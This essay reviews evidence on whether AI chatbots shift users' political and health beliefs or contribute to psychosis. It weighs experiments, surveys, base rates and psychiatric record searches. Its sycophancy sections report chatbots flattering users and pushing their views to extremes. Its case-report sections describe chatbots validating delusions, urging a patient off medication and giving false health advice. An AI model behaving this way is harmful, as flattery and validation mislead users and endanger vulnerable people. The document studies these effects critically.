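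A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. A man gives an idea a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true idea as a false one, so each endorsement doubles his odds. After four endorsements they are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the chatbot would have endorsed the idea anyway, he has learned nothing and his estimate should still be 20%. He reasoned correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a similar case with an experiment on 557 people. Sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them too readily, can raise people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

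### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

Selection into use also applies to the choice between chatbots. If conservatives prefer Grok, its users will be more conservative than ChatGPT's even if neither product changes anyone's mind.

There is limited room for such sorting among Americans in general so far, because so many use the same product. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. EMI Research Solutions' *From I've heard of that to I use it*, a market research survey, found recent ChatGPT use among 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The split is sharper among people who work on election campaigns, who are unusually partisan. In Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT,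 and almost all Grok users were Republicans.

Differences in how much Democrats and Republicans use AI may have little to do with politics. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at least weekly in late 2025, but that the gap disappeared after they controlled for education, industry and occupation. If a study found that heavy users were more liberal, the reason might simply be that more of them were graduates with office jobs.

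In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between four models, shown under either their brand names or neutral labels. They picked the same model again 71% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In the paper's simulations, developers train each model on its own users' feedback, and models that start out identical drift apart politically. If this happened in practice, users' beliefs would shape the model itself as well as its answers, which would make a correlation between a model's politics and its users' politics even harder to interpret.

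### Surveys of users' beliefs

No panel study seems to have followed chatbot users to see whether their politics become more extreme or they take up conspiracy theories. The closest survey evidence comes from KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, which polled 2,480 adults about vaccine myths in May 2026. Of those who asked AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought it definitely or probably true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. The association remained after KFF controlled for factors such as age, race, education and party.

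People who distrust doctors may both believe the myth and take their questions to a chatbot. KFF's figures allow a rough check of this explanation using the bias formula behind the E-value, under which a confounder can't produce a ratio larger than its own association with the outcome. Belief in the myth was about 1.6 times as common among people without a health care provider they trust (39% against 24%), while the ratio associated with AI use was 1.75 (35% against 20%). The lack of a trusted provider therefore can't explain the whole raw gap by itself.

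People who got health information from social media at least weekly were 2.3 times as likely to believe the myth as people who never did. By the same formula, social media use could explain the whole gap between weekly AI users and never-users if the weekly AI users were at least four times as likely to be in that weekly social media group. A difference that large is quite possible, and KFF does not list social media use among the factors it controlled for.

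Experimental evidence on the same kind of belief points the other way. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,858 people research political topics, including vaccines, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in false claims fell by almost the same amount in both groups. This makes it less likely that chatbots generally spread vaccine myths, but it doesn't show that KFF's respondents were unharmed. The institute chose the topics, so many participants probably had no strong view to defend. Someone who already distrusts vaccines may ask a more leading question and get a worse answer.

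### What assigned chatbots do to opinions

The best-known experiments on agreeable chatbots are by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. The team attributed the change in attitudes to the chatbots presenting one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the chat to the chatbots validating them. Participants also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased.

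A chatbot's agreement can also strengthen private opinions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and repair it. According to the 2025 preprint of the paper, sycophancy increased people's sense of being in the right by 62% when they read a reply about an invented quarrel, but by 25% when they chatted about one of their own. The second figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

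Other experiments have used chatbots to weaken beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In a later study of 955 people, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, belief fell whether or not participants knew they were talking to an AI.

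Chatbots can also reduce hostility between political parties. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican or with one that argued about cats and dogs. The study excluded anyone who sent the chatbot no messages. If some people left because they didn't want to talk to a Republican, the two groups were no longer quite comparable. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots agreed or disagreed with participants while posing as members of their own party or the other one. Polarisation fell when the chatbot went against expectations, for instance by agreeing while claiming to belong to the other party, so an agreeable chatbot doesn't always polarise people.

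All of these experiments show what a chatbot can do in a session, but not how much chatbots change the opinions of people who choose their own, because those people may react differently from the average participant. Suppose that 60% of people would choose a sycophantic chatbot, and that using it would make their views only 2 points more extreme because they already hold strong views. The other 40% would become 7 points more extreme if they used it. An experiment that assigns the chatbot at random would find an average effect of 4 points (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7). In everyday life, only the first group uses it, so the average effect on users is 2 points. The effect could as easily be larger among users than in the experiment, if the people most drawn to flattery are also the most affected by it.

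The average effect also depends on how much users discuss politics with chatbots. If one user in ten ever does, an effect of 2 points on those users averages 0.2 points across all users. The effect could build up over repeated conversations or fade between them.

### A quarter of a million first episodes

Since 2025, newspapers and doctors have described people who developed delusions after weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot. Some of these cases ended in deaths. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it, and is a main symptom of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. The number of reported cases is weak evidence on whether chatbots cause psychosis, because psychosis was fairly common before chatbots existed.

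Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of how often adults aged 18 to 64 have a first psychotic episode. The answer was 26.6 per 100,000 people a year (95% interval 22.0 to 31.7). If a billion people use chatbots and fall ill at that rate, then

1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000

of them will have a first episode each year, or about 730 a day, even if chatbots have no effect. If 1% of users are heavy users, about 2,660 of these episodes will follow heavy use. Journalists and psychiatrists could fill years of publications with them.

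A real harm could also easily go unnoticed. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, they would cause nearly 27,000 extra first episodes a year. But the interval for the baseline estimate runs from 220,000 to 317,000, so nobody could detect the extra cases by comparing a worldwide total with that estimate. The true uncertainty is wider, because rates differed greatly between places and 79% of the studies came from Europe.

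Heavy users probably also have a higher base rate of psychosis than other people, since they scored higher for psychosis risk than lighter users in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. First episodes of psychosis are more common in men and young adults, so an app popular with young men would have more cases among its users for that reason alone.

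OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With a billion users, that would be 700,000 people. This figure includes everyone who is ill that week, whereas the 266,000 includes only new cases. The number of people ill at any time is roughly the number who fall ill each year multiplied by how many years their illness lasts. At Jongsma and colleagues' rate, 0.07% of users would be ill at any time if the average patient spent about 2.6 years with symptoms that show up in chats. OpenAI's figure also includes mania, so it can be explained without any effect of chatbots.

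### What case reports can still show

A single case can be convincing when doctors understand every step that led to the symptoms. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 publications, most of them about individual patients. One patient was a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after getting false medical information from a chatbot. He became paranoid and hallucinated. Bromide poisoning is a known cause of both symptoms, so the base rate of psychosis hardly matters in his case.

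In another case from the review, a 19-year-old with a first psychotic episode confided in a chatbot for hours a day. It encouraged him not to take his antipsychotic medication and told him that "all chemicals are poisons". He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild his contact with other people. Even if the chatbot did not cause his psychosis, it could have prolonged the illness by keeping him off treatment. This hypothesis is more specific than "chatbots cause psychosis", and researchers could test it with prescription records.

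Most reports leave more room for other explanations. A 26-year-old woman came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative after two sleepless nights with GPT-4o, which assured her that she was not crazy. She was also taking stimulants. Her symptoms returned after she had stopped her medication and while she was still using AI. When a side effect disappears after a patient stops a drug and returns when the patient restarts it, doctors treat this as evidence that the drug caused it. In this case, stopping the medication could explain the relapse as well as her AI use could.

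Sleep loss makes the direction of causation unclear in many of these cases. Insomnia can contribute to psychosis and is often an early sign of it, and people who can't sleep have more time to chat. A chatbot that keeps someone up until dawn could therefore contribute to psychosis, but the chat log would look the same if the illness had kept the person awake.

Chat logs can at least show the order of events. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital after a week of confusion and total insomnia. Her parents had found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. A log like this can show whether the idea of supernatural powers first appeared in the girl's messages or in the chatbot's, but not whether a healthy child would have asked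 about past lives. She also had a fever and a cold, so her doctors had physical causes to consider.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several factors in the patient's decline, but not the main cause.

### Searching psychiatric records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions. He and two colleagues later searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025, covering 53,974 patients in one region of Denmark, for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. In 38 cases the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, and delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for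 company or to learn about their illness.

These counts can't be used as rates of harm or benefit, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and had more reason to record a frightening conversation than an ordinary one. Mentions increased over time, but so did chatbot use and press coverage. Østergaard and colleagues stated that the notes were not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard said he was "quite certain" of a causal link but called his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he nevertheless argued that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Both positions are reasonable, since advising a few vulnerable people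 to be careful requires less proof than claiming causation.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at an American medical centre. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before.

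Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. Delusions often draw on whatever technology is around, so a delusion about ChatGPT doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT contributed to it.

Of the patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 18% of psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also come from how doctors take notes. They ask a new patient's family what happened in the past few weeks and hear about the chatbot, whereas they may mention ChatGPT in the notes of someone they have treated for ten years only because it came up in conversation.

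The team also notes that 24 of the 28 cases (86%) date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. That period covers about 57% of the study. Growth in chatbot use could easily produce this imbalance, and the team accepts that its design can't establish causation. It is less careful when it writes that its prevalence of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%. The first figure is the share of patients whose doctors wrote something down at any time in more than three years, and the second is the share of users whose messages showed possible signs of illness in a single week. Agreement between them would mean little, and OpenAI's figure is about five times as high.

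### Comparing patients with others and with themselves

A case-control study would supply the comparison that these record searches lack. It would compare earlier chatbot use between people who have just had a first psychotic episode and similar people from the same population who have not. Suppose 20% of the people without psychosis were heavy users and heavy use raised the odds of psychosis by 50%. The study would need about 535 patients, and as many people without psychosis, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. At Jongsma and colleagues' rate, recruiting that many patients in a year would mean enrolling every first episode among about two million adults.

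Such a study should use logs rather than memory, because patients' families search the past for causes and other families have no reason to. It also has to measure use from before the illness began. Psychosis often develops over months, during which people may withdraw from friends and become preoccupied with odd ideas. Heavy chatbot use in those months could be an early symptom, which would be reverse causation.

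A self-controlled study compares different periods in the same person's life and includes only people who became ill. In a hypothetical study, 200 patients each had one relapse in a year and each used a chatbot heavily for three months of that year. If use made no difference, about 50 relapses would occur in the heavy months. If 80 did, the monthly relapse rate would be twice as high in the heavy months as in the other months, because (80 / 3) / (120 / 9) = 2.

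Timing is also a problem for this design. If a coming relapse keeps people awake and they use the chatbot heavily on those sleepless nights, 80 relapses could fall in the heavy months even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers would need daily records of sleep and symptoms to see which changed first. A relapse can also stop someone's use, if a hospital or a parent takes the phone away, and the following months without use or relapse would then make heavy use look dangerous. Comparing the weeks just before a relapse only with earlier weeks avoids this second problem but not the first.
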